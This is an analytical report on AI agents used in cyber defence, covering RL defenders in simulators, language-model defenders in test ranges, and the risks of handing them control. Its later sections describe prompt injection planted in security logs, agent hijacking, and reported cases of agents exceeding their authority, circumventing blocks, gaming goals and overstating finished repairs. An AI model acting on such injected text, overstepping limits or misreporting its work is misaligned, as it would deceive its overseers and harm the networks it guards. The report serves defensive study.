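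CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It now releases such updates in stages, checks for problems after each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If each crash cost only the $100 assumed for isolating a laptop, the outage would have cost $850 million. Sending the update to 1% of the machines first, and stopping when they crashed, would have reduced that to $8.5 million.

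Staged releases also delay protection. With four one-hour stages, a new rule would take about four hours to reach everyone. If one update in 10,000 were as faulty as CrowdStrike's, staging would save an average of about $84,000 per update, so it would be worthwhile unless the delay let attackers do more damage than that. Staging would probably be worthwhile for most updates, but an update against a worm as fast as Slammer would arrive too late.

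Cloudflare has had similar failures. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and that a failure on 5 December lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications it serves. The first failure began with faulty data for a model that identifies automated visitors. The second happened while engineers were rushing out protection against a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, according to TechInformed (2025).

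Cloudflare says it has since changed its software's rules for data it cannot read, which should now make the software keep using the previous version or, if there isn't one, let traffic through unchecked. This follows from the threshold formula, because most web traffic is harmless and blocking all of it would be worse than briefly letting some attacks through. A DNA company whose screening software failed should instead hold every order, since waiting does it little harm.

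## When is a narrow defensive agent enough?

A pre-authorised response works less well when the right action depends on how the intruder reacted to the last one. Suppose an intruder controls a laptop and needs four minutes to take over a nearby server. Wiping and reinstalling the laptop takes five minutes, so the intruder would take over the server first. Cutting the connection between the two machines takes one minute but stops 200 employees from working, and the intruder may know another route. The defender has to weigh these actions again after every move, without knowing exactly where the intruder is. A narrow agent might make these choices well enough while people keep strict limits on everything else it can do.

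### Four limits on an agent

Bengio and colleagues suggest making agents safer by limiting their knowledge to one field, their actions to a small set and their planning to a short horizon. They also argue that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal. This implies that limiting an agent's lifetime, by erasing its memory after each incident, should make it harder for an unwanted goal to survive. The table applies these limits to the narrow agent in the phishing case, whose job is to contain stolen mail accounts.

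| Limit | Example | What it should prevent | What it costs the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent trains only on mail logs and past account thefts | Deceiving staff or attacking other systems | It may misread an unfamiliar attack |
| Actions | It can delete messages, end sessions and force password changes | Damage outside the mail system, even if an intruder takes control of it | It can't follow an intruder to a file server |
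| Planning horizon | It considers consequences only for the next hour | Long plans, such as gathering access now to use later | It undervalues harm that is weeks away |
| Lifetime | It loses its memory when the incident closes | Carrying a goal from one incident to the next | It forgets the early signs of a slow attack |

Developers can narrow an agent's knowledge by training it on data about one task, or by training a small model to imitate a general one on that task. The first method looks safer because the small model might learn more than the task requires. Ordinary software can limit the agent's actions by refusing any that are not on an approved list, whatever the agent has learned. But people have to choose the list carefully. In Enriquez's test, Microsoft's Defender locked everyone out of the network using only one permitted action, disabling accounts.

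Bengio and colleagues would also have their guardrail check whether a narrow agent's actions would cause harm, either soon or much later. The guardrail's predictor must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around the guardrail. This is easier to achieve with a narrow agent than with a general-purpose one. A short list of actions also helps, because the predictor can estimate the harm of all 100 choices before the agent picks one, which it could not do if the agent wrote its own commands.

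Checking actions one at a time may miss collusion, which Bengio and colleagues consider possible even among narrow agents. Suppose one agent cleans infected machines, another reports infections to staff, and training penalises both for every infection reported. They could learn to leave some infections unreported, though no single action would look harmful. A predictor could not score every combination of actions instead, because five agents with 100 choices each have ten billion combinations at every step. Developers could reduce the risk of collusion by rewarding the reporting agent only for accuracy.

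### NATO's design for a defensive agent

In 2016 NATO set up a research group to speed up the development of autonomous agents for cyber defence. Kott, Pihelgas and Panico (2018) explain in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* that the group was formed because isolated vehicles, sensors and weapons need a defender of their own. Human operators cannot easily reach these systems or react fast enough to attacks on them.

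The group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) describes an agent that runs on the system it protects. The agent senses what is happening and infers the system's state, plans and selects an action, carries it out, coordinates with other agents where possible, and learns from the results.

An AICA has only one task, but it is designed to move between machines, learn as it works and cooperate with similar agents, largely without supervision. These abilities would help on a battlefield where operators are out of reach. They also make it harder to predict what the agent will do after months in service, and a group of such agents could collude.

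Kott's later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), calls the AICA "a doer, not merely a watcher" and argues that autonomous defenders must replace human-based cyber defence. The argument is strongest for a vehicle that nobody can reach. A company with analysts on duty can use a much more limited agent that hands them the cases it can't solve.

### Learning to defend a simulated network

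Researchers usually train narrow defenders by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. At each step it tries to choose the action that leads to the largest total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the number of points it receives t steps later. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts the agent's neural network so that choices that turned out better than expected become more likely.

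Training a narrow defensive agent with reinforcement learning takes far more practice than real attacks could provide. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes defenders trained on 100,000 games of 100 steps each. A company attacked once a week would take more than 1,900 years to face that many attacks. Researchers therefore use simulators such as CybORG, an open-source program that models a computer network under attack.

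The CAGE challenges, organised by defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, are contests to build the best defender in CybORG. The first two used a small company network and the third a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). The fourth, CAGE 4, tests whether a team of learning agents can defend a larger organisation, according to its organisers (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). Five agents each defend one part of the network for 500 steps.

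The state of the game is the network's layout and the machines the attacker controls. The layout changes from game to game, with one to six servers and three to ten staff computers in each subnetwork. The agents can't see which machines the attacker controls and have to infer it from alerts about suspicious activity.

Each agent can wait, analyse a machine, plant a decoy, remove suspicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy, or block and allow traffic between parts of the network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, report that analysing a machine or planting a decoy takes two steps, removing software takes three, and restoring a machine takes five. The attacker needs four steps to break into another machine, so a defender who starts restoring the first machine as the attacker starts on the next finishes too late.

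The reward consists entirely of penalties. In *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the team loses between 1 and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts a machine or a legitimate user's request fails. The penalty depends on the part of the network and the phase of the organisation's mission. The team also loses a point each time it orders a machine restored, because nobody can use the machine in the meantime. A defender would therefore lose many points by restoring machines at every alarm or by never restoring any.

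### Unfamiliar attackers

Early learned defenders did well against the attackers they had trained against. The winner of the first CAGE challenge lost an average of at most 8.1 points in 100-step games against two scripted attackers, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A defender loses 10 points for every step that the attacker controls the main operational server. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winning team trained one specialist against each attacker and a third policy to choose between them.

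A top entry in the second challenge, from Cardiff University, also relied on a specialist for each attacker. King and colleagues tested it against versions of the same attackers that had a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. The Cardiff defender sometimes chose the wrong specialist for these slower attackers, even though they should be easier to stop. In the worst case its score was 1,982% worse, a loss of about 21 times as many points. King and colleagues' own defender did about as well as it had against the originals, or better.

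Changing a scripted attacker's priorities can also make it much more damaging. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard CAGE 4 attacker but uses them in different proportions. It breaks into machines faster, keeps returning to those it already controls and spends less time exploring. They tested it against the two leading CAGE 4 defenders whose code is public. KEEP, which King and colleagues built, lost 1,116 points against Wrecker, compared with 187 against the standard attacker. H-MARL Expert, which uses hand-written rules to choose among learned skills, lost 843 points, compared with 136.

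Shaikh and colleagues compared attackers trained by reinforcement learning with attackers built on language models that had no training for the task. They used two simulators, CAGE 4, with H-MARL Expert as the defender, and Cyberwheel, also with learned defenders. The table gives the share of games in which the best attacker of each type disrupted at least one machine.

| Network | Reinforcement-learning attacker | Language-model attacker |
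|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

In the largest network, the reinforcement-learning attackers rarely gained the administrator rights they needed. A company that tested its defender only against them would have thought it unbeatable, but a language model beat it in more than half of the games. The 18% in CAGE 4 may also be too reassuring. Two of the three language-model attackers gained full control of a machine in at least 96% of games but seldom then did damage. All three used models much weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

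In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to plan attacks, and another model turned the plans into programs. Four learned CAGE 4 defenders scored 628% worse on average against these programs than against the standard attacker. Language models that were only given instructions did much less damage.

These trained attackers had practised against the same defender they faced, which a real intruder could do only with a copy of it. But if a defender protected thousands of companies, getting a copy would be worth the effort.

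*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) reports that CAGE 2 defenders improved significantly after retraining against attackers with new abilities, and still resisted the original ones. But retraining can take days, so, like a newly written rule, it protects later victims better than the current one.

### Unfamiliar networks

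A CAGE 2 defender typically chooses from a fixed list of 145 actions, as in the *Ask the Expert* (2026) experiments. Two of these apply to the whole network and 11 apply to each of its 13 machines. A fourteenth machine would add 11 actions that the agent had never tried. Real networks often gain and lose machines, so an agent that needed retraining after each change would be of little use.

Simply renumbering the machines can defeat a defender that has learned their positions in the list. When King and colleagues did this in CAGE 2, one version of their defender lost 1,951 points, about as many as an agent choosing at random. The scores of their other versions changed by less than 2%. These versions treat the network as a graph of connected machines and judge each machine the same way wherever it appears in the list. They still struggled when the researchers added eight staff computers, which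 nearly doubled the number of machines open to attack.

The approach carried over well to the changing layouts of CAGE 4. King and colleagues' defender was the best learned one in the contest but came fifth overall, behind four that followed hand-written strategies. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) describes extensions, also developed using CAGE 4, that let existing agents defend networks of a new size or layout without retraining. These results suggest that developers can largely solve the problem of changing networks. Changing attackers are harder to handle because they can look for whatever the defender has failed to learn.

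### Better decisions or better detection?

Rice and colleagues also ran an experiment to help separate poor decisions from poor detection. They added a simple rule to each of the two CAGE 4 defenders. The rule had perfect information about which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. It barely helped against the standard attacker, but against Wrecker it recovered about 67% of KEEP's extra losses and 59% of H-MARL Expert's. The researchers also tested a purely rule-based defender with the same perfect information. Their figures imply that it lost about 275 points against Wrecker, far fewer than either learned defender lost without the added rule.

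These results suggest that better detection could help more than better choices when the attacker is unfamiliar, and a non-agentic predictor could provide some of that detection. They don't show that rules can replace agents, because no real detector is perfect.

Some of learned defenders' success may also come from preparation. Claypoole (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that decoys in CAGE 2 blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have directly given the attacker privileged access. People can plant decoys before an attack without using an agent.

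CAGE scores are also an uncertain measure of skill. When an agent is busy with one action, the simulator silently discards any new order, but it still deducts a point if that order was to restore a machine. Penalties for restoring machines make up 41% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Training is also unreliable. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points, and the resulting agents' average losses ranged from 190 to 317 points. A company that trained its own agent could not assume it would match the published one.

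Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning on a live network. The evidence for such policies therefore comes almost entirely from simulators, where an action such as restoring a machine is a single command. On a real network, each action may involve several systems and can fail halfway.

### An attacker who works over weeks

The usual training gives agents a short planning horizon. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes CAGE 2 defenders trained in 200-step games with a discount factor of 0.99. A loss 200 steps ahead therefore counts for 13% as much as a loss now, and the effective horizon is about 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. If each step lasts a minute, that is less than two hours. An intruder might wait three weeks, or 30,240 steps, before doing damage. A discount factor of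 0.99997 would extend the horizon to three weeks, but developers would have to simulate much longer games and give up one of the limits meant to keep the agent safe.

A short horizon is less of a problem if the agent loses points for every machine the intruder controls, as well as for any damage the intruder eventually does. The agent then scores better by removing the intruder right away, however long the intruder planned to wait. In CAGE 4, defenders lose no points for the early stages of an attack until the attacker does damage, so an agent trained that way learns little about removing an intruder who stays quiet. Developers could correct this by changing the penalties, without extending the horizon.

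Memory is a harder problem, because weak signals like those at Hugging Face give a clear warning only when combined. If an intruder produces one signal every three days and the agent's memory lasts a day, the agent never has two signals to combine.

Defenders can keep long-term memory outside the agent. A predictor could add up signals over several months and start a new agent when the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The predictor would have no power to act, the agent would have no lasting memory, and people could inspect the record that passes between them. A narrow agent could then probably handle a patient attacker who leaves enough traces. If the attacker leaves no traces, an agent with a longer horizon would not help either.

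Some choices over those weeks call for judgement. Suppose defenders find an intruder on one machine and suspect it controls four others. Cleaning the first machine immediately may warn the intruder, but waiting until they find the others gives it more time. An agent that looks two hours ahead would tend to clean the machine at once. People can make this decision instead, because a patient attacker gives them days to think. Meanwhile, the agent can watch the machine and isolate it as soon as the intruder starts to spread.

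The greatest danger comes from an attacker that prepares for weeks and then acts everywhere at once. If it controls 50 machines and one defensive agent needs a minute to isolate each, the attacker can use the last machine for 50 minutes. Several agents could work in parallel, and the company could close the connections between parts of its network. But a defensive agent that plans weeks ahead would have no advantage once the attack had started, so defenders need to find as many of the 50 machines as they can beforehand.

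## Do general-purpose AI agents defend better?

A general-purpose agent can keep following an intruder where a narrow agent would reach its limits. According to *COHORT* (2026), defenders built on language models can also explain their choices and adapt to new networks more easily than agents trained only by reinforcement learning. But general-purpose agents are less predictable than narrow ones, which can only choose from a short list of actions.

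| Defender | What it needs beforehand | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | People who foresaw some sign of the attack | Attackers who stay below its threshold |
| Narrow trained agent | Many thousands of simulated attacks | Unfamiliar attackers |
| General-purpose agent | Broad access to logs and controls | Unfinished work, and damage to working services |
| Human analyst | Training, and someone on duty | Nights, and large numbers of alerts |

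### One incident from start to finish

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested AI defenders against AI attackers on realistic copies of company networks. One exercise modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran both sides. The defender had a map of the network, the administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had only the internet-facing addresses.

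The defender first mapped both networks and found malware that the exercise's designers had left there to represent an earlier break-in. It removed the malware, repaired a monitoring tool whose security certificate had expired, wrote 17 rules for the two outer firewalls, and scheduled scripts to look for trouble every few minutes.

The attacker then started scanning the mail servers and guessing passwords, which set off 4,157 alerts. The agent connected the alerts to a single attacker 32 minutes after the attack began. It took another 16 minutes to block the attacker's address on both firewalls and the three mail servers. It then checked the result with scripts, which recorded 757 blocked packets and no new connections. The attacker spent the next six hours disguising its address and trying to tunnel through a remote-access console, but never took over a machine.

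No person approved any of these steps. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, expects agents in ordinary companies to investigate alerts and carry out routine containment within set limits, while people approve anything that could disrupt critical systems. Under that arrangement, the agent could read logs and block an outside address by itself, but someone would have to approve the 17 firewall rules, because a wrong one could cut hospital staff off from their systems.

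The agent took 16 minutes to contain the attack, which was not especially quick. An analyst on duty who needed 15 minutes to decide and two to block the address would have taken 17. The agent also made mistakes. It initially allowed traffic from a block of 256 addresses, including the attacker's, when it meant to allow only one, and its firewall rules would have been lost if the machines had restarted.

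A repeat of the exercise casts doubt on how much the agent contributed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replaced the defender's model with a smaller one, alias2-mini. It put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network, so it never detected the attack. The attacker still took over nothing, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Without any defender, the attacker had captured three machines in its first four hours and the whole network after about 48 hours. The researchers ran each defended test once, for less than seven hours.

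### Patching, intrusion and keeping services running

In the most careful comparison of attack and defence, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 capture-the-flag matches on the hacking training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams receive identical machines with security flaws. Each team defends its own machine and tries to break into the other's to capture "flags", planted files that prove the break-in. The platform also deducts points when a machine's services stop working.

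Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of its target. The 23 matches gave results for 46 teams.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
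| Patched a flaw and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did far better than attackers when patching one flaw counted as success, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.019). But a team could meet that standard while leaving another flaw open, and the defenders' lead disappeared when they also had to keep services available.

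The agents' own changes probably caused some of the lost service. In the published match records, 14 of the 25 teams that patched something lost availability points, compared with 7 of the 21 that patched nothing. Balassone and colleagues saw defending agents repeatedly change settings unrelated to a flaw, such as those for remote login. Attackers or fragile machines may also have caused some of the losses.

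The paper concludes that attack and defence are about equally hard for AI under realistic conditions, but it has too few data to establish that. Under the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-percentage-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The short matches may also have helped defenders, since an attacker needs time to work through several stages. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so these results don't describe fully autonomous defence. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents in this study and the 2026 exercises.

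### AI defenders against stronger AI attackers

In another set of tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the attacker an hour to capture flags on two simulated company networks. On the smaller one, with six machines, the attacker captured all six flags when there was no defender. A defender on one web server reduced this only to four, because the attacker found the same flaw on the web server next to it. When a defender controlled all six machines, it secured them within about three minutes, and the attacker captured no flags.

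The attacker also captured nothing on the 30-machine network, where it had taken 20 flags when there were no defenders. The defenders did this by setting every machine's firewall to block all traffic not specifically allowed, which made every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags but didn't measure whether anybody could still use the network, which the CAGE scores take into account. A single fixed rule could also have cut every machine off from the network, probably sooner.

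The defender failed to protect a simulated technology company with about 20 machines. It changed every password in the company's central login system and blocked an address after thousands of password guesses, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and searched the records, which included the defender's own commands and, in them, a new administrator password in plain text. It used that password to take over the central login system.

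The defence still slowed the attacker down. Taking over the network took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and the attacker gained full control of 6 machines instead of 11. The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the larger model, and removed older malware that the larger model had missed. Four hours in, however, it locked itself out of its own computer by switching off password logins without setting up another way in. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

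Attackers do even better when they can study the defender's work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had one agent repair a flawed program and another attack the repaired version. The attacker could read the repair, the defender could see the attacks, and both kept their earlier sessions. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the program's code. In one round that the researchers examined closely, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the new code and found a way around it.

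The 115 wins overstate how often this happened, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Rounds in the same session were also not independent. A separate measurement found a lower rate, with another attack still working in 92 of 524 tests (18%) after a defender's changes had stopped the original one, although some of those tests involved unfinished repairs. An intruder in a company's network usually can't read the defender's code, so it would have to learn by trying things and watching the response.

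Agents can also misjudge whether they have finished. Heldt and colleagues checked 12 cases in which an agent reported that it had completely repaired software with undisclosed flaws, and nine of the repairs earned less than full marks. An agent's report that it has contained an intruder therefore needs a separate check. A simple program can often do this, for example by testing whether a connection the agent reported blocking still works.

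### How well do agents investigate?

An agent needs only read access to investigate an incident. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 AI models do this. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into ten cloud computers and saved a copy of each disk. For each break-in, an agent received the disk copy and the alerts from a security product, and had to explain the attack and write a plan for cleaning up the computer. Three other AI models scored the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

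The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%. No model found and planned a fix for everything on even one computer. The agents were good at explaining activity that had triggered alerts, but much worse at finding activity that had not. They averaged 75.4% for finding the intruders' programs and other traces, but only 58.8% for finding the ways intruders had arranged to get back in. Every model scored lower on planning the cleanup than on detection. An analyst who followed one of these plans without checking it could easily leave the intruder a way to return.

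*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent investigates an alert or merely repeats it. Its 794 test cases are based on 129 patterns from past incidents, and its scoring assumes that no attack took place unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on analysing incidents and sorting alerts, and concluded that they still need better reasoning and reliability. The software around a model also matters. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which models without tools or a structured way of reasoning needed human help to produce useful results.

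Test scores are an uncertain guide to how well AI models work in a real organisation, as the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* notes in discussing the British government's own trials of leading models in cyber defence. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using such models to look for wrong settings in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They fixed several real problems, but no attack was under way.

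### Faster investigation and the power to act

Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an alert and spends 10 of them collecting evidence. If an agent collected the evidence beforehand, the analyst would need only five minutes, and a thousand alerts would take 83 hours of analysts' time instead of 250. The agent doesn't need permission to change anything, so a mistake in its report does no harm until a person acts on it. Hugging Face's agents saved time this way when they reconstructed the timeline of the July break-in.

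Letting an agent act by itself helps when even a well-informed analyst is too slow. At night, having the evidence ready would cut a woken analyst's time from 50 minutes to 40, still well over the 22-minute deadline for the average intruder. An agent that could act by itself would have an advantage over automatic quarantine when quarantine is too disruptive or the intruder has already moved on.

Most of the tests can't separate these two gains, because they compare an agent that is free to act with a network that nobody defends. At the simulated technology company, for example, the defender's most useful step was changing the passwords. The attack lasted 12 hours, so a person could have approved that step in time. To measure the value of autonomy, researchers would need to run the same agent twice, once free to act and once limited to giving advice.

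A general model can also work within a fixed list of actions. For *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built defenders that could read only selected records and request only actions that people had listed beforehand. Ordinary software rejected any other request. In 18 trials on a small network, against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, the defenders blocked the right connection and contained the attack 13 times. The software rejected four reports because they were in the wrong format, and one defender chose not to act.

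The format errors look easier to fix than poor judgement. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), every decision the language models produced was in a valid format. A company could also set a fixed response for a rejected report, such as blocking the suspicious connection for ten minutes and calling an analyst. If that had worked in all four cases, the defence would have contained 17 of the 18 attacks.

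### Has a general agent succeeded where simpler defences failed?

*BlueSTAR* (2026) comes closest to showing that general-purpose AI agents defend better. It compares a defender that only follows fixed rules with a tiered one that applies rules first and uses AI agents for what the rules can't handle. The attacker retried after each failure, switched routes when blocked, and created new accounts to replace lost ones. According to the paper, the tiered defender closed gaps that the rules left open.

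Even so, the attacker could not see and adapt to the defender's responses, and an agent should have its greatest advantage over a rule against an attacker that can. *BlueSTAR* describes defence against such an attacker as an open problem. Six of its seven attack sequences also took place on the same simulated power company. The result depends on the quality of the rules as well. A rule that disabled any administrator account without a matching approval would also have dealt with the replacement accounts.

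In the other tests, simpler defences either worked or weren't tried. Strong passwords and login limits were enough at the simulated hospital and agency when the defender was looking in the wrong place. On the 30-machine network, the attacker relied on a web software flaw that became public in 2017 and a default password, so patching the software and changing the password would probably have stopped it. Balassone and colleagues tested AI teams only against each other. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* compares language models with trained narrow agents, but against a scripted attacker.

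None of these tests therefore shows a general-purpose agent succeeding where well-designed rules, hardening and narrow agents had all failed. To show that, researchers would need to run the same adaptive attacker against the same hardened network under four defenses: rules, a narrow agent, a general model limited to listed actions, and an unrestricted agent. They would count the machines lost and the hours of service interrupted in each run.

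## What can go wrong when defenders hand control to their own agents?

The AI defender in the simulated healthcare exercise started with the administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. It needed both to do its job, but an attacker who took control of it would have gained both. Even without an attacker, a defender with that much access can misunderstand its task, fail at the same moment as thousands of other defenders, or damage systems that belong to someone else.

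### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Intruders write part of every security log, because the log records the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. An intruder can use one of these fields to tell the AI reading the log that the attack is harmless. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tried this on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, with 120 malicious log entries in each test. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. When the planted text falsely claimed to come from a senior colleague, the model labelled 68% of the entries harmless. When the text imitated the log's own format, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack or played it down. The strongest defence, which told the model not to trust the log's contents and restricted it to fixed answers, cut the average success rate across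 all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

Newer models also make these mistakes. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, alerts with misleading text planted in the evidence. The models misjudged the severity of 27% to 56% of the alerts, but they would have got some of these wrong anyway. In 19% to 25% of cases, a model was right on the clean evidence and wrong on the poisoned version, which is a better measure of the planted text's effect.

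Deleting the suspicious text made all four models worse, because the deletions also removed evidence of the attack. Hand-written rules that set the severity whenever certain warning signs appeared, whatever the model had concluded, worked much better. Together with cleaned-up evidence, they cut failures to between 5% and 13%. The researchers wrote these rules for the kinds of attack in their test, so they would probably do less well against unfamiliar ones.

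An agent that can act may misjudge an alert, but an attacker may also hijack it. In a public contest in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. The contestants could see the agent's conversation beforehand, which a real attacker seldom can, so these rates are probably higher than a single attempt would achieve in practice.

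Real attackers can try more than once. If each attempt works with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, below the 38% and 99% predicted by the formula for independent attempts. Some targets evidently resist almost every attempt, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

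The latest models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures, in which attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browsing agent, no attack worked, although OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved (The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). These are general tests, but an agent that defends a network reads far more text written by attackers than an office assistant does.

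Researchers also measure attack success differently. In *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge rated 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while a programmed check rated 15.4% as successful. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares published rates from 24% to 98% and warns against combining them into one figure, because some studies count any instruction that gets into an agent's memory and others count only harmful actions.

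Developers harden agents by collecting attacks that worked and retraining on them, but a bigger collection can give worse protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two attack tools. The model retrained on one tool's 7,132 successful attacks failed in as many as 19 of 40 difficult new cases, while the model retrained on the other tool's 4,282 failed in at most 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security unless the attacks are known to be varied.

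Researchers have also hijacked agents during defensive work. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a demonstration by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf that turned popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their user and let the attacker run code. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work. An agent's tools can also contain planted instructions. The vendor Ox Security found such instructions or tampered tool descriptions in 22% of the suspicious tool servers it examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

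The best defense against hijacking is to keep the agent from carrying out actions directly. Barbieri and colleagues did this by having ordinary software check each of the agent's requests against an approved list. An attacker who took over such an agent could trigger only actions on that list, but could also make the agent report nothing. To guard against that, a company can let the agent add evidence to alerts but never close them. Analysts would still have to look at every alert, so the agent would save them less time than intended.

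### Defenders that exceed their orders

An agent can do harm without being hijacked if it pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The defenders on the 30-machine network protected every flag by making every server unreachable. A defender whose goal is to reduce alerts could switch off the sensors.

The clearest evidence that current models exceed their authority comes from the 2026 tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered real systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that in some of these tests, the developers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left a route to the internet open.

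An agent that believes it is in a simulation can attack a real company while following its instructions. Similarly, a defensive agent with an outdated list of its employer's machines could wipe a server that now belongs to a customer.

OpenAI's agents kept looking for other routes when something blocked them. A defender's agent needs the same persistence to follow an intruder who keeps changing course, but it may also treat a limit that people set as one more obstacle.

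These attack tests don't show how often an agent would exceed its authority during ordinary defensive work, but even a low rate could matter. If a company's agents took 20,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 exceeded their authority, it would happen about once every five days.

A company can use a guardrail to check its defending agents' actions, though each check takes time. It should also keep the agents' activity logs on systems the agents cannot change, because a defending agent with administrator rights would start with the kind of access to its own monitoring that OpenAI's agents had to steal in July.

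### When many defenders run on one model

Suppose 1,000 companies use defensive agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer one each year, and outside experts can help them. If all the agents share one model and one weakness, there may be no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. The average is the same, but there aren't enough experts to help 1,000 companies at once. The faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hospitals and airlines at the same time in this way, without any attacker.

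Protective software can also give attackers a way in. In March 2004 a worm called Witty spread through a flaw in one company's firewall and security products, a day after the flaw became public. Within half an hour it infected about 12,000 computers running those products.

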